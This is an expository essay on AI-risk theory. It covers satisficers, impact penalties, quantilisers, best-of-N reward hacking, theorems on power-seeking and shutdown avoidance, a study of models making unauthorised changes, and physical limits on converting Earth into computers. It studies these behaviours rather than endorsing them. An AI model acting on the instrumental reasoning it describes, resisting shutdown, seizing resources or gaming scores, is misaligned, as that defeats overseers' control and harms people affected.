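The argument is weaker when the target is easy to reach. Staying a satisficer and becoming a maximiser are then both acceptable, and the definition of a satisficer does not settle which it will do. Armstrong agreed that it would need some way to break ties. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the danger depends on how soon it comes across "build a maximiser". If it takes the plan that uses the least energy, it will probably leave the planet alone, but that safety comes from minimising energy use, which makes it a maximiser of a different quantity. Armstrong showed that satisficing does not rule out the worst outcome, but not that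 satisficers tend towards it.

A target can also be too high. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, a recent paper on learning, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The agent scores each option by subtracting the target from the option's average result, then multiplying by the share of past attempts spent on that option. Suppose one slot machine pays out 70 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. With a target of 60 per cent, the agent can settle on the better machine. With a target of 80 per cent, both machines fall short, and trying either one more often lowers its score. The agent keeps switching, and in the long run about a quarter of its attempts go to the worse machine. The paper confirms that exploration does not settle when the target is too high. An AI told to be more certain than its instruments allow would be in a similar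 position.

Some researchers still think the right direction is to build agents that don't maximise any objective. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* sets out a programme for doing this, on the grounds that there may be no single function that would make a powerful AI behave morally.

### Bounded utility

Designers could instead put an upper limit on the score. Suppose the score stops rising at nine paperclips, and a plan offers a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 clips and otherwise none. The expected number of clips is ten, so a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least nine expected clips would accept this one. An AI with a capped score calculates that the plan is worth only 9 × 10^-100, so it rejects the plan and makes nine clips.

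The cap removes the incentive to produce vast quantities, but a maximiser still gains by making it more certain that its goal has been met. Suppose the AI scores 1 for having at least one pink car and 0 otherwise. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one of them really is pink, a maximiser will do so.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes combining a bounded score with other goals. Its agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. No gain in paperclips could justify a loss on any of the first four. The paper proves that the chance of violating a safety requirement stays bounded if the agent learns each objective to within a small error and plans nearly as well as possible.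 The difficulty then lies in learning the first four objectives, and especially in deciding what counts as an impact.

### Penalties on side effects

One reader of *Superintelligence 12* suggested giving the AI a longer order: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. The reader argued that if the AI couldn't understand the second half of the order, there would be no reason to think it understood the first.

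Researchers have tried to express the second half as a number. They subtract λ times the AI's impact from its task score, where λ sets how much impact matters. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), most methods measure impact as a departure from a baseline, often what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Even a tiny penalty would be enough for the AI with an order for a million clips, because no amount of checking can gain more than a millionth of the goal's value. But the penalty for a maximiser would have to outweigh the value of every clip it could make.

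*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes how measures of an AI's impact developed. Early ones penalised large or irreversible changes. *Relative reachability* penalises an action that leaves the agent less able to reach other states, such as smashing a vase it cannot mend. *Attainable utility preservation* gives the agent extra goals and penalises any action that substantially changes how well it could pursue them. Building a planet-sized computer would make an AI better able to pursue almost any goal, so the penalty would be large even if no rule forbade building one.

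Choosing the baseline is difficult. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) notes that an agent may be penalized for changes it didn't cause if it compares the world with its starting state. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, an AI that cures a dying patient could reduce its measured impact by letting the patient die afterwards. The paper therefore uses a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for an action's effects, and never for doing nothing. But an AI could then start a slow process with little penalty and do nothing while it ran, unless the measure covered enough of the future to include the process's later effects.

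Another gap in attainable utility preservation is that it protects only the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. If an AI flooded a village but could still do everything it could do before, the penalty might be small.

Designers also have to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism* replaces the fixed value with one that adjusts while the system runs, and proves limits on how often violations occur. This is an advance for small, frequent failures, but it protects much less against a failure that can happen only once, since the system cannot learn from it.

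Current systems cause small side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal. The risk was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but the rate was still 8.4 per cent on unambiguous tasks that contained a trap. These changes are far smaller in scale than infrastructure profusion, but the results mean that designers cannot treat success at a task as a sign of low impact.

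### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a remedy, the *quantiliser*, that doesn't require anyone to define impact. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work, which Taylor published in 2016. A quantiliser starts with a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each ordinary action, such as the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. It imitates the base distribution when q is 1, and becomes a maximiser over the same actions as q shrinks towards zero.

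Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways in which a human manager might run a factory. At q = 0.01, the quantiliser keeps the ten that score highest. Each had one chance in 1,000 and now has one in ten, so its probability has risen 100-fold, and no action's probability can rise by more. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the general rule:

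quantiliser's chance of an action ≤ base chance of that action / q

If a human would take some disastrous action once in a billion decisions, a quantiliser at q = 0.01 takes it at most once in ten million. This holds even if that action has the highest score, in which case a maximiser would choose it every time. The expected harm from using the quantiliser is also at most 100 times that from using the base distribution. Taylor proved that quantilising is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm within such a limit.

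The rule addresses part of Armstrong's argument. Building a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice, but if people almost never do it, a quantiliser will rarely do it either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that this protection may not last, because a quantiliser has no special reason to keep the same method when it improves itself or builds a new agent. It might write a maximiser simply because programmers often write optimisation software.

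A quantiliser's safety depends on its base distribution, and it isn't obvious where a trustworthy one would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* examines the idea of training a language model on human writing and asking it how a good person would do the task. The model might imitate someone who thinks he is good but isn't. A quantiliser at q = 0.01 would need about 100 such answers to choose from, and as q falls, the chosen answer might come from increasingly unusual characters, including a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. The post concludes that a quantiliser becomes more dangerous roughly as it becomes more powerful. A base distribution that treated all outcomes as equally likely would be worse still, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers of this sort among the decision-makers it studies.

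Hidden benefits from some ordinary actions can also offset hidden harm from others. Suppose that, among the 1,000 ways of running the factory, the ten with the highest scores each do 99 units of damage that the score omits, while the other 990 each do one unit of unrecorded good. A human manager then does no net hidden damage on average, but the quantiliser does 99 units every time. Carey's version of Taylor's theorem covers such cases as long as there is a limit on how much unrecorded good an action can do. With a limit of one unit, 99 units of damage is the worst case. Without a limit, the quantiliser has no guarantee. The need for a limit is a concern when an AI's decisions could do enormous good or harm.

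Quantilising also becomes less safe over a long series of decisions. If an AI quantilises twice at q = 0.01, a particular pair of actions can become 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as likely as before. After three decisions the factor can be a million. The AI could therefore carry out a harmful plan made of many innocent-looking steps. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for it. But it assumes in effect that the harm from different decisions adds up, which excludes plans whose steps are harmful only in combination.

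Carey tested the method on three simple simulated tasks. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line, but its score rewarded being far to the right, so an agent trained to maximise the score parked on the right-hand hill. In another, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser fell over. In the third, an agent playing pinball ran up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers did better than the maximisers on the true goal in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players only with the robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball, although pinball was the only task for which the theorem gave any guarantee.

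Developers already use a close relative of quantilising with current AI systems. In *best-of-N* selection, a model produces N answers and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. Selection can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was before, so N corresponds to 1/q. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that the method goes wrong when the scores are accurate only for typical answers, and proposes subtracting points from answers whose scores are uncertain. This works if the program can detect unusual answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same problem in models that control robots. As N grew, the program increasingly picked actions it had overrated. The researchers then fixed N at 75 and chose among the actions at random, favouring those with higher scores. This helped only modestly, and no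 one setting was best for both safety and success.

The hardest practical question may be who sets q. *Embedded Agency* compares q to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk rises until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. Goldilocks' law, from Marklund and colleagues, also leaves this problem open. If a company lowered q from 0.01 to one in a million, the upper limit on the probability of the one-in-a-billion disaster would rise from one in ten million to one in a thousand. The company might still see only better results for hundreds of decisions.

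## Whether most goals favour taking resources

Bounded scores, impact penalties and quantilisers all restrain an agent that would otherwise gain by taking more resources. How much developers need them depends on how many goals reward taking more. Developers can avoid such goals if they are few and unusual. But if nearly all goals reward taking more, a developer who gets the goal somewhat wrong will probably build an AI with a reason to collect matter and energy.

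### Drives and convergent goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro listed drives to protect oneself, to keep one's objective from being changed, to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. For example, an AI whose objective is to make paperclips can expect fewer of them if someone destroys it or changes its objective to making fewer, so it has a reason to prevent both. He allowed for exceptions, including some unusual systems that would aim to modify their own objectives.

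Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals.

Thorstad thinks that inference combines claims that need separate arguments. The weakest, which he calls *Goal Realization*, is that things like resources would help with many goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue them. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the stronger claim that many would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

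He gives the example of money, which would help with many of his own goals. He would still not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The story in which an AI converts the planet depends on the catastrophic claim, or something close to it.

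### A forest the AI doesn't care about

In 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a formal model of why an AI might take things it has no interest in. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the model as dividing the world into separate regions. The agent decides how to spread its resources among them, and what it spends at one step determines what it has at the next.

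Suppose a paperclip AI has 100 units of energy and its score depends only on what happens in the region with its factory. Another region contains a forest, and clearing it takes 10 units and yields 15. The AI has 100 units to use on paperclips if it leaves the forest alone and 105 if it clears it. For any plan that leaves the forest alone, there is another that clears it, puts the extra five units into the factory and is otherwise the same. If clearing the forest took 20 units, the AI would leave it alone.

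The forest is in the same position as the hospital that competed with a paperclip factory for electricity. If clearing the forest were profitable, the designers could save it only by giving it more weight in the objective than five units of energy are worth in the factory.

The example assumes that the AI has a use for another five units. An AI might have no use for them if it had finished its order and faced a small penalty for further checking. Tarsney also points out that much of the result depends on the model's specific rules about regions and resources. The result supports Goal Realization in worlds that work this way, which is less than Bostrom claimed.

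### Two rooms and an off switch

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a result that would not depend on rules about energy or forests. They used *Markov decision processes*, the standard mathematical setting for training agents by reward. Such a process has a finite number of states, and actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent chooses actions that collect the most reward, possibly giving later rewards less weight.

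In the paper's main example, an agent can shut itself down permanently or enter a room on the left or right, which it then cannot leave. Each room has an upper spot and a lower spot. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either. In the left-hand room, it can stay at the lower spot but must step away from the upper spot after every visit, so it can spend at most half its time there. The right-hand room offers everything the left-hand one does, plus the option of staying at the upper spot.

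Suppose the upper-right spot is worth 10, the upper-left spot is worth 6 and everything else is worth nothing. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward goes right and collects 10 at every step. If the rewards of the two rooms are exchanged, the upper-left spot is worth 10, but the agent can be there only half the time, for an average of 5. It does better to go right again and stay at the spot worth 6. Whenever going left beats going right, however, exchanging the rewards makes going right better.

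Turner and colleagues define "most" by considering every way of reassigning a reward function's values among the states. For any reward function, at least as many of these permutations favour right over left as favour left over right. The definition compares two actions, so the favoured one need not be the best choice more than half the time. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, going right gives the highest long-run average reward about 47 per cent of the time, going left about 29 per cent and shutting down about 24 per cent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that, in this example, at least three-quarters of the permutations of any reward function make it best to avoid shutdown.

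In a simpler case that illustrates the idea behind the shutdown result, an agent can settle in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. All ten are equally easy to reach, and their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in ten. With 1,000 such states, it is best one time in 1,000.

Real environments can have a great many resting states. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays at the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other resting states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions of this type would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

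An agent that cares only about its next step compares just the entrances of the two rooms, and under random rewards neither entrance is more likely to be better. The extra options inside the right-hand room matter only to an agent that looks further ahead.

### Power as average attainable reward

Turner and colleagues also needed a measure of power. They took a state's power to be how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

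power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. With the same random rewards as before, a very patient agent has a power of 0.5 when shut down, about 0.58 in the left-hand room and about 0.67 in the right-hand one.

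An action that brings more power is not always better. Turner and colleagues give a case in which the agent can take a longer route that keeps three final states open, or a short cut that leads to only two of them. The longer route offers more power (0.75 against 0.67). But for two-thirds of reward functions, the best final state is one of the two on the short cut, so taking the longer route only wastes time.

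The theorems cover only optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds. Turner and colleagues wrote that they had not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjectured that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and said that nobody yet formally understood when power-seeking disempowers others. Later work relaxed the assumption of optimality. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour, and the work on retargetable decision-makers covers many kinds of agent that can be directed towards different goals.

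### What Thorstad thinks the theorems leave out

Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics. He argues that it fails to support the catastrophic claim, for three reasons.

He calls the first *premise shifting*. The theorems bear most directly on shutdown. Someone who already believes that an AI will try to take over can use them to answer the objection that people would simply switch it off, but the theorems give no reason to think that it will try. Power in Turner's sense is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and an AI might want that position to save whales. An AI that resisted shutdown so that it could save whales would still be alarming, though Thorstad is right that resisting shutdown is very different from ruling the world.

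In his second objection, he imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in each of which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of every option in the two rooms, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the ten-state example, replacing shutdown with 91 dream states raises the chance that the best state is a harmless one from 10 per cent to 91 per cent.

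Defenders can accept this result, in which case adding a Dreamland would do much to solve the problem. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with that reply but thinks defenders who make it give up the method of counting states that the shutdown result relied on.

It does give up the counting method, though not necessarily the conclusion. To a paperclip maximiser, counting sheep is no better than counting goats, since neither produces a paperclip, but a world with a working steel mill is better than one without. The AI would stay out of Dreamland because it wants paperclips and Dreamland offers none. That kind of argument requires knowing something about the AI's goal, and counting was supposed to work without that knowledge.

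The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so the values it would have if someone shuffled them are a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing a road. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half the ways of assigning those two numbers to the two acts favour robbery. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 makes 18 of the 24 possible arrangements favour a crime. But the extra options don't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his genes, his upbringing and his capacity to learn, not from shuffling.

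Similarly, an agent trained to accept shutdown might do so because of its training rather than by luck. Thorstad would expect a superintelligence with decent training data to work out that its shutdown is better than disempowering humanity. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt this, but his objection doesn't depend on it. The objection requires only that training makes some goals far more likely than others, which is widely accepted. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to specify good reward functions, but thought it might still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

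Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained systems optimise, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human control of AI. If he is right, a theorem about the best behaviour under a reward function may not describe a system merely trained with one.

### Gallow's biased coin

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked whether rationality would push an agent towards particular choices even if its basic desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more options later. He found no bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, which includes acquiring resources and improving one's own intelligence.

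Even if most goals favour having more options, many may not. Suppose one door leads to a single prize and another leads to a choice between two different prizes, and how much an agent likes each of the three is random and independent. Two agents in three will prefer the second door, because their favourite prize is behind it, but one in three will prefer the first.

A preference for having more options also doesn't obviously lead an AI to disempower humans. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close options off, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes between choosing a path with more options and making it as likely as possible that those options remain. An AI might do the first without doing the second.

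Gallow's negative findings prove less than they may seem to. An abstract decision problem contains nothing like steel or electricity. The modeller stipulates which outcomes each choice leads to, so there is no resource for the agent to acquire. People expect an AI to seek energy because they know that almost every physical project uses it. A model that omits this fact can't be expected to yield it, and including it means assuming something about the world.

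### Free options, and options with a price

Tarsney set out to find what is true in the convergence thesis while assuming as little as possible. His agent has some objective over a finite set of final outcomes and maximises its expected score. His basic result is easy to see. If an agent has plans worth 3, 5 and 7, it can get 7. Add any number of other plans without taking those three away, and it can still get at least 7. In symbols, for any sets of plans A and B:

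best(A and B together) ≥ best(A)

An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose the larger set of options than the smaller one. If the extra options let it do a little better in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose them.

Survival fits this pattern, at least approximately. An AI that survives can do nothing, which usually gives the same result as being destroyed, and it also has other options. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of that claim in 1966.

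Gallow objects that results like this are trivial, because an ability with no downside can't be harmful by definition. Tarsney replies that they also show an agent may accept some downside to gain an ability. Suppose an AI's best plan scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It could try to seize equipment that would raise its best attainable score to 0.9, but failure would leave it with 0.2. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 29 per cent. If the equipment would only raise the score to 0.71, it would still be useful, but the AI would not accept even a 2 per cent risk of failure to get it.

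In practice, acquiring resources always has drawbacks. Digging up ore takes time and energy, stealing it risks retaliation, and iron used in a paperclip can't also be used in a bridge. Tarsney accepts that almost every real choice closes off some possibilities while opening others. He proved that, in general, no measure of power can rank all such choices so that agents with unknown goals always tend to prefer the ones that give them more power.

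The proof uses two kinds of power over a lottery. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25 per cent and splits the remaining 75 per cent equally among the other nine. An agent that objects to only one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it a score of 1 instead of about 0.92. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of about 0.11. Nobody can say which option an agent will tend to choose without knowing which kind of agent the developer has built.

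This matters much less when an agent could gain *absolute power*. With such power it could bring about any outcome it liked with certainty, so no other position could be better for it, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is a better guide to what an AI would do if it had a good chance of controlling almost everything. The thesis may be little help in predicting its behaviour in a world of many rivals, where a bid for power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life.

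### Goals that need a long time

The defenders' best reply to the charge that they are merely counting goals is to stop treating goals as random. *The Veto Variable* does this for human control by treating the possibility that people will override an AI as a hindrance to whatever goal it has. The argument needs no assumption about how goals are distributed, but it establishes only that the AI has an incentive to avoid being overridden, not that it will act on that incentive.

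A broader version starts from developers' incentives. Tarsney notes that companies have an enormous incentive to build AI systems that can carry out complex plans on their own, because these could replace human labour. Training that rewards success at long projects will tend to favour systems that behave as though they had long-range goals. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity* to explain why such goals lead to others. Certain conditions must hold for an AI to achieve something over a long period in a particular environment, much as a saw must be hard if it is to cut wood.

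Suppose that each day there is a one in 1,000 chance that something permanently stops an AI's work. A one-day task succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, and halving the risk hardly changes that. A 1,000-day project succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time, and halving the risk raises the figure to about 61 per cent. The longer the project, the more the AI gains from backup hardware, spare funds and fewer interruptions. If commercial training favours long projects, the agents people build may be more inclined to gather resources than randomly chosen ones.

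This is a good argument for Goal Pursuit, but a less convincing one for catastrophe, because the same training can reward restraint. A company that hires an AI to manage a three-year construction project will also penalise it for exceeding the budget or taking cement from neighbouring sites. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that extra resources or continued operation could become useful to an AI, depending on the system and its constraints, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power.

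Defenders can answer that restraint learned under supervision might not last once an AI could take what it wanted without being caught. In Thorstad's bank example, he refrains because of his values, not because he fears the police. An AI that had learned only to avoid penalties would be more like someone who refrains out of fear of the police. Theorems about most reward functions can't settle which kind of AI training produces, because that depends on the particular system.

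An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so obliging that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. In his sense, each has absolute power over the order, and none has deprived the others of it. This works because they all defer to one another and want the same toppings anyway. Matter is harder to share. Two agents can both know a proof, but they can't both use the same tonne of iron for different things at the same time.

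Writers disagree about how strong the case has to be. Thorstad holds that the catastrophic claim is very strong and needs an equally strong argument, particularly when governments base policy on it. Tarsney, who doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Both can be right, because the theorems fall well short of showing that an AI would disempower humanity, but a developer about to release a system that might be able to do so would need better evidence that it is safe than the weakness of the theorems.

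## How much matter could be converted, and how fast

Even if an AI had a reason to take the Earth's matter and the power to do so, physics would limit how fast each kilogram could compute, how little energy the computing could use and how quickly the heat could escape. An AI that wanted computers would run short of energy and ways to get rid of heat after converting only a tiny fraction of the planet.

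### From programmable matter to computronium

The word "computronium" appeared in print in 1991, in connection with the work of Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They were interested in *programmable matter*, a material that could imitate almost any physical object by simulating it. One can picture it as a block of tiny identical cells, each repeatedly updating its state by a rule that depends on its neighbours. One rule might make the block simulate a flowing liquid, and another a growing crystal. Toffoli (2021), in a summary of his career, described CAM-8, a machine that he and Margolus developed between 1987 and 1993 to embody this idea. Its design had no maximum size, since builders could always add more of the same units.

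By the end of the 1990s, people were using "computronium" to mean matter that computes as well as possible, whatever it simulates. When someone on a mailing list asked where this use came from, Leitl (1998) quoted Margolus, who expected the most powerful large computers of the distant future to be crystals of identical computing elements. Identical elements would be easier to design, build, test and control. Yudkowsky included the word in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and writers on AI risk have mostly used it in this newer sense.

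The best material would depend on the task. A long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last runs fastest on a compact machine, because signals travel shorter distances. A task that splits into many independent parts can use a machine spread over a large volume. An AI searching for one very long proof might therefore use different computronium from an AI running billions of separate simulations.

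### How fast a kilogram can compute

A bit flips when a physical system moves from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, and the more energy the system has, the shorter the time. Margolus and Lev Levitin proved the version that most writers now use:

operations per second ≤ 4E/h

E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10^33 operations a second.

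Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this limit to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the machine into more parts that work in parallel doesn't raise the total, because each part has less energy and runs more slowly.

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. His formula, mc²/h, gives about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus-Levitin theorem gives the idea a sounder basis.

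Lloyd's figure is disputed. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit about a thousandfold for a machine working on many things at once, and a billionfold for one working step by step. In the other direction, Stephen Jordan argued in 2017 that quantum algorithms could use arbitrarily little energy for each step. These disputes matter little in practice, because no known design comes close to any of the figures.

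Nearly all the energy in a kilogram of matter is in its mass. A computer that used all of it would have to turn itself into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at around a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors, and correcting them produces heat. Lloyd calculated that even with only about one error in ten billion operations, the machine would need to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, through the surface of a one-litre box. He also considered squeezing the kilogram into a black hole, which would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations.

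His more modest design leaves the matter intact. It stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, or about 10^25 bits in a kilogram, and flips each bit 10^15 times a second, giving 10^40 operations a second. When he wrote, experimenters had already stored bits on single nuclei and flipped them as fast as the energy involved allowed, but with fewer than ten bits at a time. In a larger version, reading out 10^23 bits once through a single connection carrying 10^12 bits a second would take about 3,000 years, so the machine would need an enormous number of connections.

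For comparison, a current server with eight AI processors performs about 3 × 10^16 simple operations a second, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, from a series on how fast automated industry could grow. Even if the whole server weighed only one kilogram, Lloyd's modest design would be about 3 × 10^23 times faster.

### Energy and heat run out before matter

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum cost for erasing information. The laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one. If a memory cell that might hold 0 or 1 is reset to 0, the difference has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules, and random motion is heat. The minimum heat for each erased bit is:

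heat = kT × ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the cost is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so its whole output would pay for about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second.

If each operation in Lloyd's modest design erased one bit, one kilogram would need 2.9 × 10^19 watts. The Sun's entire output could power only about 13,000 tonnes of it, while the Earth has a mass of 6 × 10^21 tonnes. A kilogram working at the full 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second would need the output of about 4,000 Suns.

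Reversible computing is a loophole in this calculation. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible steps, which lose no information and so have no minimum heat output. Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off much less heat than ordinary ones. But a real machine would still have to erase its errors. If one operation in a million required an erasure, the Sun could power 13 billion tonnes of Lloyd's modest design, or about two trillionths of the Earth's mass.

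Existing computers use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. The eight-processor server uses about 12 kilowatts, which works out to 4 × 10^-13 joules per operation, or 140 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. This comparison exaggerates the waste because each operation involves many bits, but better hardware could still do far more with the same energy.

On Earth, the heat would be a problem long before an AI used the whole Sun. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. To do this, a perfect radiator of the Earth's size would need a temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18 °C, which scientists call the Earth's *effective temperature*. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. If machines gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the total would double and the temperature would rise by a factor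 of 2^(1/4), or 1.19:

255 × 1.19 ≈ 303 kelvin, a rise of about 48 degrees.

The greenhouse effect keeps the surface about 33 degrees warmer than the effective temperature. If that difference stayed the same, the average surface temperature would be about 63 °C. Four grams of Lloyd's modest design would produce enough heat to cause this if every operation erased a bit.

Ordinary industry could also produce as much waste heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight. People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts, so this would take 12 or 13 doublings. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because the Earth absorbs most of that sunlight anyway, but the supply of sunlight would stop growth at about the same point.

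Heat also removes much of the reason to turn the planet into one solid computer. Processors deep inside would have to release their heat through the surface. At 300 kelvin, the Earth's surface radiates enough heat for about 8 × 10^37 bit erasures a second, whether the computer is a metre thick or extends to the core. The extra material could store data but would allow little more irreversible computing. Doing more would require spreading the matter out in space to give it more surface area.

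Robert Bradbury proposed a computer made of nested shells around a star, called a *Matrioshka brain* after the Russian nesting dolls. The innermost shell collects the star's light, uses the energy to compute and radiates the waste heat outwards. The next shell runs on that heat at a lower temperature, and so on. Erasing a bit at 30 kelvin takes a tenth as much energy as at 300, but a cold surface radiates heat very slowly. To give off the Sun's whole output at 300 kelvin, a shell would need a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 30 kelvin, it would need a radius 100 times larger, more than five times as far out as Neptune. Inner shells let the builder use components that work at different temperatures, but the temperature of the outermost shell sets the total number of erasures.

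In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that a civilisation could do about 10^30 times as much computing if it saved its energy until the universe had become much colder, so an AI might gain by waiting. Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this holds only if all waste heat must go into the background radiation of space. The universe already contains other places to put the heat, so waiting brings no such advantage.

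### Taking the Earth apart

To spread out the Earth's matter, an AI would have to lift it against gravity. This would take about 2 × 10^32 joules, or about 38 megajoules per kilogram on average. Burning a kilogram of cooking oil releases roughly as much energy as lifting each kilogram would take. The Sun gives off the total in a week, but the sunlight reaching the Earth would take about 40 million years to supply it.

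The AI could leave the matter where it is and rearrange it chemically, but that isn't necessarily easier. If rearrangement takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, a figure that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas has used for machines that consume living material, processing the whole Earth would release 6 × 10^32 joules. If the heat escaped only as fast as the planet absorbs sunlight, this would take about 150 million years. If the AI let the surface heat up to 1,000 kelvin, it would still take about 650,000 years.

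To convert the Earth quickly, an AI would need equipment in space that could collect far more sunlight than reaches the Earth. Removing half of the Earth's mass in a year, for example, would take about 1 per cent of the Sun's output throughout that year, or 20 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The AI would have to build the equipment first, and how long that took would depend on how fast its machines could make more machines.

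### Eighty-two doublings

If a machine can build a copy of itself from raw materials, and each copy can do the same, the total mass of machines doubles with each round of copying. One kilogram of such machinery would reach the Earth's mass after a little over 82 doublings, because 2^82 is about 5 × 10^24 and the Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^24 kilograms. This would take about three and a half days if each doubling took an hour, or about 82 years if each took a year.

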